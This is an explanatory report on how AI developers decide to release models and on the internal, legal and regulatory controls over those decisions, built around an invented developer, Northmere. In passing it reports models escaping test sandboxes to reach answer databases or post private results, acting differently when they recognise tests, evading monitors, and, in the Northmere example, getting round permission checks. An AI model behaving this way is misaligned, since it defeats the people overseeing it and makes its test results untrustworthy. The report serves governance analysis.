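# Internal controls on AI developers' decisions to release and deploy models

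## How an AI developer decides to release a model

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and offers them as products, such as chatbots, or as services that other firms build into their own software. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, used the term only for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. It argued that such models are hard to govern because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and because a developer has limited ability to prevent misuse once outsiders have the model.

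A release decision is a decision to make a model, or a new version or capability of it, available to people outside the company. Developers largely make these decisions themselves. Internal controls are the rules a company uses to limit its own freedom in making them. They cover who decides, who has to check, who may stop a launch, and how pay rewards or punishes the people involved.

### From training to general release

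In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI divides the process into three stages. During research, staff train the model, test it and use it inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment begins when the company opens it more broadly to people and organisations. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring while it is still unsure how a model behaves, and more on the model's trained behaviour as access widens.

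Training produces many versions of a model. The developer first trains it on an enormous mix of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as a good assistant would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes taking snapshots at various points in this process and keeping a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access and securing it against theft. A test result applies to the version tested, so readers need to check whether customers will get that version.

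Once a model is useful, the developer's own staff and systems start working with it, often well before any release. This internal deployment usually lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities in cyber-attack, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Developers have a commercial reason to use models internally first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) pointed out that AI researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so a model that can do some of their work helps the company that has it pull further ahead. They expected that some of the strongest systems would never be released.

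A model can do harm even when only the developer's own staff can use it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts two episodes that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, both involving versions that the public could not use. In one, models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database that held the answers to the test they were taking and belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In the other, a model instructed to keep its benchmark results private got onto the internet and posted them. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of that second model had exposed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, and that it had paused access. The UK's AI Security Institute made the broader point in *Towards technical best practice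 for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. The decision to let staff use a model therefore deserves its own controls.

Developers often release a model in stages. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying users were to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company kept the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a still smaller group of testers. Anthropic released its September model in two forms with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, went only to vetted people and organisations. A developer therefore usually has to decide who gets the model,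 in what order, and with which safeguards, as well as whether to release it.

Release decisions continue after launch. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document, when it launched the model. Within four weeks, the card's change log had entries for two sibling models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for "dots", always-on agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf) that run on Astra. Adding an agent to a model that is already public doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change the risks, so it is also a release decision, though a smaller one.

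### What the decision-makers have in front of them

Developers usually test models with a safety framework in mind, a published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards and decisions. OpenAI describes its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it is deployed, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

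A developer first gathers evidence about a model's capabilities, which can take a lot of work. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score, but it might have seen the test's material in training (contamination), so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke through both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

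Separate tests check whether the safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a model into helping, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has classifiers that look for misuse and monitoring that can halt a task, so decision-makers cannot judge whether the product is safe from the refusal rate alone. In another test, OpenAI gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and deliberately left surrounding security systems exposed as a tempting shortcut. Sol, without its production safeguards, took the shortcut in 56% of the tests, and Astra took it in none.

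Developers also use evidence from people outside the company. Anthropic ran most of the Fable and Mythos 5.1 tests in-house, but the outside evaluators it engages contribute to what it calls its "launch decision-making". One of these evaluators saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. Anthropic also let some customers run their own tests on the earlier Claude Fable 5 before its general release. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and promised four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Developers may also use outside research, expert advice and what they have learned from models already on the market, all of which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists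 as sources for its risk assessments.

### Why the tests leave a choice

Even this much evidence seldom settles whether to release a model, and some of the reasons are permanent. No developer can test a model in every situation it will meet, so testers rely on proxies and hope the results carry over, as OpenAI explains in *How we measure alignment*. (Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developer intends.) A dangerous failure may be too rare to appear in testing, or even in months of ordinary use. Monitoring a model in use also leaves gaps, because monitors miss things and a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next.

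Models can also recognise tests and may behave differently in them. OpenAI found that models that reasoned a great deal about how they would be graded or monitored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by lowering its scores by a fixed amount, because it does not know in advance whether the tests make the model look better or worse than it is. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

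A developer may release a model while some test results remain unresolved, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tested a version without safeguards on running influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The test appeared saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between strong models, and the targets were simulated people. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive". It judged that the model fell short of its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but held that view "with some uncertainty". It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, after recent incidents made it less sure.

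OpenAI's findings on Astra were mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, less likely to put incriminating material there, and sometimes able to evade monitors when testers asked it to. If the flags depend partly on what a model writes while it reasons, some of the drop could be misbehaviour that went undetected. Six days after launch, OpenAI added to the document's passage on limitations that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

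Safety frameworks leave developers considerable discretion. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the judgment that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the same test results meet that standard, and those interpreting the results work for a company with competitors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that Astra arrived days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. None of this shows that anyone judged badly, but it does show why the method of judging needs some protection from schedule pressure.

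Releasing a model means accepting residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, on behalf of people who had no part in the decision. A developer can make this decision more disciplined by requiring a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calls the idea an "aspirational north star" and concedes that rigour is harder to achieve with AI, where each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

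### Controls, safeguards and the power to stop

Safeguards and controls fail in different ways, though people often confuse them. A safeguard acts on the model, like a classifier that blocks requests for attack code, and it fails when a user gets around it. A control governs the decision to release the model. An example is a rule that nobody may launch the model until the head of testing has confirmed in writing that the classifier works. This control fails if the company launches without the confirmation, even if the classifier turns out to work perfectly. If the model happens to work well, a broken decision process can go unnoticed for years.

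The most common control is a release gate, a point that a model may not pass until stated conditions are met and a named person or body approves. OpenAI added a gate before Astra's internal use by introducing alignment tests that could block that use. A period of restricted deployment followed before staff more broadly could use the model as a coding agent. The tests act as a control only if the company follows the rule that a bad result holds the model back.

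Some internal reviewers can only advise on a release, while others can stop it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A launch can go ahead against this kind of advice, however expert, prompt and blunt it is. A veto is a power to stop a decision that the decision owner, the one named person who makes the decision and answers for it, cannot override. Companies grant advisory roles far more readily than vetoes because an adviser still has to persuade the decision owner.

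### Ten days before a launch

Northmere, an invented developer, is the running example here. Each year it makes eight major releases and about 100 smaller release decisions, such as whether to release a new version, give its agents a new tool or widen access to another group of customers. That is roughly two decisions a week, too many for the chief executive to study each one or for the board to see more than a few.

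Northmere's next major model is due in ten days. A rival has just launched, and Northmere's sales staff have given customers the date. Then the results of a late test come in. Testers gave the model 400 office tasks in which a permission check blocked its way, to see whether it would look for a way round the check. It did so in six tasks, compared with two out of 400 for the previous model. If the two models were equally prone to this, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still occur by chance nearly three times in ten. In some of the six cases, the model also wrote in its reasoning that the setup looked artificial.

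The head of product thinks six in 400 is noise. The researcher who ran the test sees a tripling in the kind of behaviour that Northmere's safety framework is meant to catch. She wants a larger, more realistic test, which would take about three weeks, but they have only ten days. Both have a reasonable case, and the framework requires safeguards that "adequately reduce" the risk but sets no numerical threshold.

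It would have helped Northmere to settle several questions before that argument began. Who makes the decision, and would everyone in the meeting name the same person? Who checks the researcher's result, and do they report to someone who wants the launch? Can anyone block a release that the chief executive has approved? What does the head of product gain by shipping on time, and what would the researcher lose by getting the three-week delay they asked for? After a year and about 108 decisions, how could a board member or an outsider find out whether these arrangements had ever changed what Northmere did?

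## What courts and regulators can and cannot do about a release

Suppose Northmere's head of product wins the argument and the company releases the model on schedule. The case for strong internal controls depends a good deal on whether a customer, shareholder, state official or member of the public who wanted to prevent the release could have done so.

The usual argument, which is largely right, is that courts and regulators cannot stop a release, so only a company's own rules can constrain its decision. Courts mostly respond to harm that has already happened, and only when someone with a right to sue brings a case. Damages do little to deter a company when the harm it might cause is many times larger than everything it owns. Regulators can demand documents and fine a company that fails to produce them, but they learn most of what they know from the company itself. The claim that they cannot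 refuse a release needs amending, because in June 2026 a US government order led a developer to switch off two models it had already released.

### Suing the company after the harm

Most suits over a dangerous product are tort claims, in which an injured person seeks compensation from whoever carelessly caused the injury or sold the defective product. In a US federal court, the claimant also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A release decision on its own injures nobody, so someone who only fears that Northmere's model will bypass a permission check has no claim yet.

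After harm occurs, the claimant has to prove that the developer is legally responsible for it. Suppose criminals use Northmere's model to write an attack that shuts down a hospital. The hospital must show that the attackers used this model rather than a rival's, that they would have failed without it, that Northmere's safeguards fell short of reasonable care, and that Northmere should be liable for a crime somebody else committed. Much of the evidence is in Northmere's logs or on the attackers' computers. A paying customer can sue more easily under its contract, but software contracts usually cap the seller's liability.

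Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent harm if the company is too small to pay for all the harm it might cause, because it ignores the part it could never pay. The economist Steven Shavell described this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Some invented figures show how far a company's expected liability can fall below the expected harm from a release. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, so the expected harm (probability times size) is $500 million. If claimants could collect at most $50 billion, including insurance, and would win 40% of the time, the company's expected liability would be 0.1% × 40% × $50 billion, or $20 million, which is 4% of the expected harm. Even if claimants were certain to win, the limit on what they can collect would hold expected liability to 10% of the expected harm.

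A safeguard that halved the probability of disaster would be worth $250 million to the public in avoided harm but only $10 million to the company in avoided liability. A company guided by liability alone would therefore not pay $11 million for it. If the company's own estimate of the risk were a tenth of the true figure, it would value the safeguard at only $1 million. Higher damages awards would not help, because the company would not have the money to pay them.

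Liability deters moderate harms much better than catastrophic ones. With a 1% chance of $1 billion of harm and the same 40% win rate, expected liability is $4 million against an expected harm of $10 million, which is a real incentive. The calculation also leaves out executives' fear of losing customers, losing the value of their own shares, or going to prison. A manager may fear a 0.04% chance of ruin far more than the calculation implies. Even so, the gap between expected liability and expected harm is widest for the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks exist to control.

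### Suing the directors

Shareholders can also sue the people who approved the launch. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a claimant rebuts that presumption, the court will not consider whether the decision was wise. Northmere's board could read about the six failures in 400, hear from both sides, approve the launch and lose billions, and no director would owe anything. Delaware also allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

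Directors also have a duty of oversight, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 Delaware case. The judge held that directors could be liable for failing to monitor the company's compliance with the law, but he described this as perhaps the hardest claim to win in corporate law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court tied the duty to bad faith. Claimants must show that directors either set up no reporting system or set one up and knowingly ignored it.

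A few shareholder suits over poor board oversight do survive a motion to dismiss. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court in 2019 allowed a suit to proceed because the board had no process of its own for monitoring food safety. In 2021 a lower Delaware court did the same for Boeing's shareholders, who complained that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before two of the company's planes crashed. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement in that case. These rulings give directors a good reason to set up a safety committee but much less reason to make it effective, since a board whose committee met, read the reports and judged badly is probably protected.

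The duty also applies mainly to breaches of law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, a Delaware court declined to extend it to ordinary business risk. If no law forbids releasing a particular model, a court could well treat the release as ordinary business risk. Because shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people it hurt.

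Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is the company that runs OpenAI's business. The charter of such a company states a public purpose, and its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' profits and the interests of others the company affects. Under Delaware's statute only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, so the public cannot use it to challenge a reckless release. The shareholders who sue need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Plenty of pension funds could meet the lower figure now that Anthropic is listed. Courts would still give the directors much the same deference as before, because directors satisfy the statute if they were informed and disinterested and reached a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve.

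### Asking a court to stop a release

A court can issue an injunction, which is an order not to act. Only a preliminary injunction, which applies before trial, could come in time to stop a product launch. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, shows how hard it is to get one. Musk sued in August 2024, arguing that OpenAI had taken his donations on a promise to remain a nonprofit and had then enriched its leaders by moving to a for-profit structure. The dispute was about OpenAI's corporate form, not a model, but a claimant trying to stop a release would face the same test.

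The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out that test in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The claimant must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. A stronger showing on one point can sometimes make up for a weaker one on another. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that the public would suffer irreparable harm if OpenAI had made a binding promise and broken it. But she refused the injunction because the emails that Musk relied on left his chance of winning "a toss-up".

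Other parts of the motion failed for reasons that would be obstacles for any outsider. Musk's company xAI offered three news articles as evidence that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its rivals, but the judge treated them as hearsay and gave them little weight. A complaint about two people with ties to both OpenAI and Microsoft failed because they had left OpenAI's board before Musk added the claim. Under California law, only the attorney general, the nonprofit itself, its members, directors and officers, or someone the attorney general authorises can sue over self-dealing by a nonprofit's directors. Musk's past membership was not enough to let him sue.

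In the spring of 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He had asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted the advisory verdict the same day. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

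The jurors in Musk's case against OpenAI did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They thought any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 (IBTimes Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). So no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise about its mission, and the case offers no guidance on whether a court would enforce a company's promises about safety. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict also took 21 months to reach, while OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months.

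State attorneys general are in a stronger position than Musk was. Lovely pointed out in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that they have clear standing to protect a charity's purpose and could have sued to block OpenAI's restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware instead reached agreements with the company. But their power to protect a charity's purpose would not reach a developer like Northmere that had never been a charity. Another suit, which the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) mentions, seeks to make Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX stop developing AI. Plaintiffs seeking a preliminary order in such a case must meet the same conditions.

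To block Northmere's launch, a claimant would have ten days to learn of a confidential test result, find a law that the launch would break, and persuade a judge that irreparable harm was likely. Six failures in 400, on office tasks that the model may have recognised as artificial, would be very unlikely to persuade the judge.

### What three laws require now

Legislators can act before harm occurs, as those in California and New York have. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent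 danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to resemble California's law, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which adds detail, including on how to allocate responsibility for risk within the company.

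| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Does a release need approval? | No | No | No |
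| Can an official stop a release? | No | No | The European Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a company that refuses |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $600 million in the EU. The EU also comes closest to having the power to stop a release, but the Commission would normally use that power on a model already on the market, after evaluating it and finding a serious concern. New York's legislature went further than either in 2025, when it passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

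Two states are also adding outside checks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Under a law in Illinois, frontier developers will before long need an independent auditor, and California is about to begin approving and supervising bodies that verify AI risks. An auditor can expose a broken process and embarrass the company, but that does not give the auditor the power to hold back the model.

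Maheshwari and colleagues found that all three legal frameworks require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risk. In California, a large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The EU's position is less settled, because the AI Act's duties generally begin when a developer places a model on the EU market and may not cover a model used only internally. None of the three laws lets an official order a developer's staff to stop using a model that no one outside the company has yet.

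### When the US government stopped a model anyway

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order, which is meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the order covered even foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody.

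The government was concerned about a way of bypassing Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), officials had heard about it from an Amazon researcher, through Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic replied that the same technique worked on models that had been on sale for months. Within about two weeks the Commerce Department restored access for some trusted US organisations, and by the end of June it had lifted the controls entirely, after Anthropic added safeguards. Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) adds that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that a new executive order had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before trusted partners receive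 it.

A US official can therefore stop a model quickly. This power even covered use by some of the company's own staff, which none of the three safety laws lets an official halt. But it is a poor substitute for a release gate. Reddie called export controls a blunt tool, built for goods and information that cross borders, and it is unclear what counts as an export when the model stays on American servers and customers reach it over the internet. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than rules made under statute. The official also acted only after the release, and only because a researcher at another company had noticed something and that company's chief executive passed it on, so Northmere should not rely on this kind of intervention.

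### What a regulator can see

An official who can block a release still has to know when to do so, and the developer knows things the official may not, such as which versions it tested, which tests it dropped and what its engineers argued about. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies what a regulator can achieve if it sees only a model's outputs on a limited sample of tests. It proves that keeping every provider that breaks the requirements out of the market, while bringing in every provider that meets them, is possible only when no mixture of failing models can pass.

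The condition does not hold in this invented example. A rule requires a model to refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests in biology and at least 90% in cybersecurity. One model scores 100% and 84%, and another scores 84% and 100%, so both fail. A provider that sends each request at random to one of the two will score about 92% on both and pass, although every request still goes to a model that fails one of the requirements. Tightening the rule can close this loophole, but it also shuts out some honest providers. Long checklists of separate requirements are especially prone to the problem. The proof assumes that the regulator cannot look inside the company, so it also supports giving the regulator that access.

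Even a regulator with strong powers and the right to inspect can depend on the company it regulates, as aviation shows. No new airliner design can enter service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA lacks the staff and expertise to check everything, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid the people who did this work on the 737 MAX.

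Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. During development Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the plane did not know. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators for the US House transportation committee later found that the FAA had delegated too much of its certification work to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld important information. They also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did this work, in which about four in ten respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

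In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the manufacturers' employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. It did not end delegation, because the FAA could not do the work without it. AI regulators are newer, have fewer staff and oversee a technology that even its developers struggle to test. They will also depend on developers' employees, and on whether those employees can report unwelcome results without retaliation.

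### The proposals of autumn 2026

Anthropic made two proposals for federal law about six weeks apart. The first was a draft bill that the company had shared privately with members of Congress and that leaked in October. It would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, critics doubted that any government would ever meet that standard. They also objected that the bill would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

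The word "imminent" greatly narrows this power. A model that evades permission checks in six of 400 tests may be dangerous when a million people use it for a year, but nobody could say that disaster was about to happen. The government would also need to learn of the danger, assemble evidence and go to court while the company controlled most of the records. The power could still matter in an extreme case, but it would leave a decision like Northmere's to the company.

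Anthropic's chief executive published the second proposal on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The plan has five parts, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report:

- Developers would assess risks before they release models and also when they train or use them internally.
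- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors.
- Officials could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

Unlike the leaked bill, the plan would allow states to pass stricter rules. Companies that complied would also remain liable in tort, which does some good for moderate harms.

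Critics disagree over whether the plan goes too far or not nearly far enough. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In August, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, had attacked a related idea for a regulator that would test and approve models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that it would cause delays, let China win and protect the companies that helped write the rules. On the other side, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) cites safety experts who say the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and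 Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

Sacks's worry about queues is serious. Northmere makes about 108 release decisions a year, and a regulator that took a month over each would have about nine open at a time from this company alone. Congress could require approval only for the eight major releases, but a new tool for an existing agent can be riskier than a new model. Much would then depend on whether a release was classified as major or minor, and the company would usually be the first to decide.

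Ramzanali and Lenhart object that all these schemes assume a capable public agency that does not exist, and they propose that Congress create one. They also examine the proposal for an industry-run regulator modelled on FINRA, which supervises US stockbrokers. They argue that FINRA works as well as it does because it enforces laws that Congress passed and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

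### Three objections

The argument that outside bodies leave the release decision to the company may be consistent with the details above and still be wrong about what to do next. One objection is that it underestimates financial pressure. Companies change their behaviour to avoid lawsuits, and an insurer that would have to pay for harm can demand audits, charge reckless companies more or refuse cover. This objection is probably right about the moderate harms that make up most of what goes wrong with software. Northmere's lawyers, for example, will care a lot about an agent that deletes a customer's files.

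Insurance does much less for catastrophes. A firm that cannot pay for the whole harm has little reason to insure against the part it would never pay. If the law required the company in the earlier example to carry another $50 billion of cover, its expected liability would double to $40 million, still only 8% of the expected harm. When the United States wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and in 1957 Congress passed a law that limited the industry's liability and promised public money. Boeing was insured and had a great deal of money and reputation to lose, but the 737 MAX still went into service.

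Congress could change present law by requiring developers to obtain a licence for each major release, which would take the final decision away from the company. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven US regimes for enforcing security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It rates government-enforced standards highest for the security achieved and the likelihood that companies comply, and self-regulation lowest on both. The paper is about protecting models from theft and misuse, and its ratings are judgments about regimes that do not yet exist for AI. But the reasoning also applies to releases, because companies are less likely to follow a rule if they see a rival ignore it without penalty.

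Licensing would give internal controls a new purpose, which is to provide the licensing agency with honest test results, a record of who disagreed and some assurance that staff had not hidden bad news. The FAA already had the power to withhold a certificate, but that kind of power is of limited use without reliable information from inside the company.

The most serious objection to self-restraint is that it may be empty when nobody outside the company can enforce it. The people who write a company's internal rules can usually rewrite them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Ramzanali and Lenhart draw a similar lesson from the leaked bill, which would require less than Anthropic had publicly called for. Amodei welcomed the White House's voluntary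 accord with AI developers, but in the same passage he said that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

Anthropic's own conduct gives some support to each side. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. It was a real sacrifice that no law required. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before using an advanced new model in research to improve later ones, while the plan it wants Congress to adopt would require 60 to 90 days. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the shorter wait is a sensible trial or the most a company will accept while its competitors do nothing.

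*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concluded that, in most AI laboratories, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but cannot stop anything. Internal controls are therefore necessary under present law, because usually nobody else with the relevant facts can stop a launch after a worrying test result. They may not be sufficient, because a chief executive determined to release a model can overrule or rewrite many of them. The paper offers the history of banking supervision as a reason to start with them anyway. That supervision began as an agreement among the banks it covered and only later became law.

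A large developer can already give its internal rules some legal force by putting them in its published framework. SB 53 makes it a violation for the developer to break that framework, and California's attorney general can enforce the law. Northmere's framework requires safeguards that "adequately reduce" the risk, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that any launch broke that rule. If the framework also barred launching a model while a test ordered by the head of testing was unfinished, launching in ten days, with the researcher's three-week test still running, would be a plain breach. The fine would be at most $1 million, but the breach would be on record, and Northmere's directors would have a harder time explaining it as a business judgment.

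## Listing the decisions and naming an owner for each

Northmere's argument over six failures in 400 is about the last of many decisions. Months earlier, somebody chose to train a model this large. Somebody else let the staff use it as an agent, and somebody set the permission test at 400 tasks. Customers now have a launch date, and the company has spent most of the money. The chief executive can still refuse to launch, but refusing in the last ten days costs far more than it would have at any earlier point.

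If Northmere names an owner only for the release, the control comes at the point where it is hardest to say no. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar argument about record-keeping, writing that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions and that a company's records have to cover the earlier ones that made it inevitable. The first step is therefore to list the decisions that lead to a release.

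### Finding the decisions that matter

A practical way to build the list is to work backwards from the last launch, asking at each step what would have happened if someone had said no. Most steps can be left off the list, because a later check would have caught the mistake. The steps to keep are those that are hard to undo or that remove a later chance to check.

Starting a large training run belongs on the list because it commits so much money and produces weights that someone could steal, even if the company never sells the model. Security has to be ready before the run starts, so the person who approves the run needs a forecast of the model's capabilities.

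The seemingly technical choice of tests can settle the result, because whoever picks the number of tasks decides how much the company can know on launch day. Suppose Northmere had a rule that its models must evade permission checks in fewer than 1% of tasks, and that it must show this in a test with the usual 95% confidence. In a test of 400 tasks, only a model with no failures would pass, so the previous model, with two failures, would not. With 3,000 tasks, a model could fail 19 times and still pass. A model whose true rate was 0.5% would then pass about seven times in eight, and one whose true rate was 1.5% would almost never pass.

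Internal deployment is hard to reverse because once several hundred engineers rely on a model every day, withdrawing it slows all of their work. Nobody had to consider that slowdown the week before.

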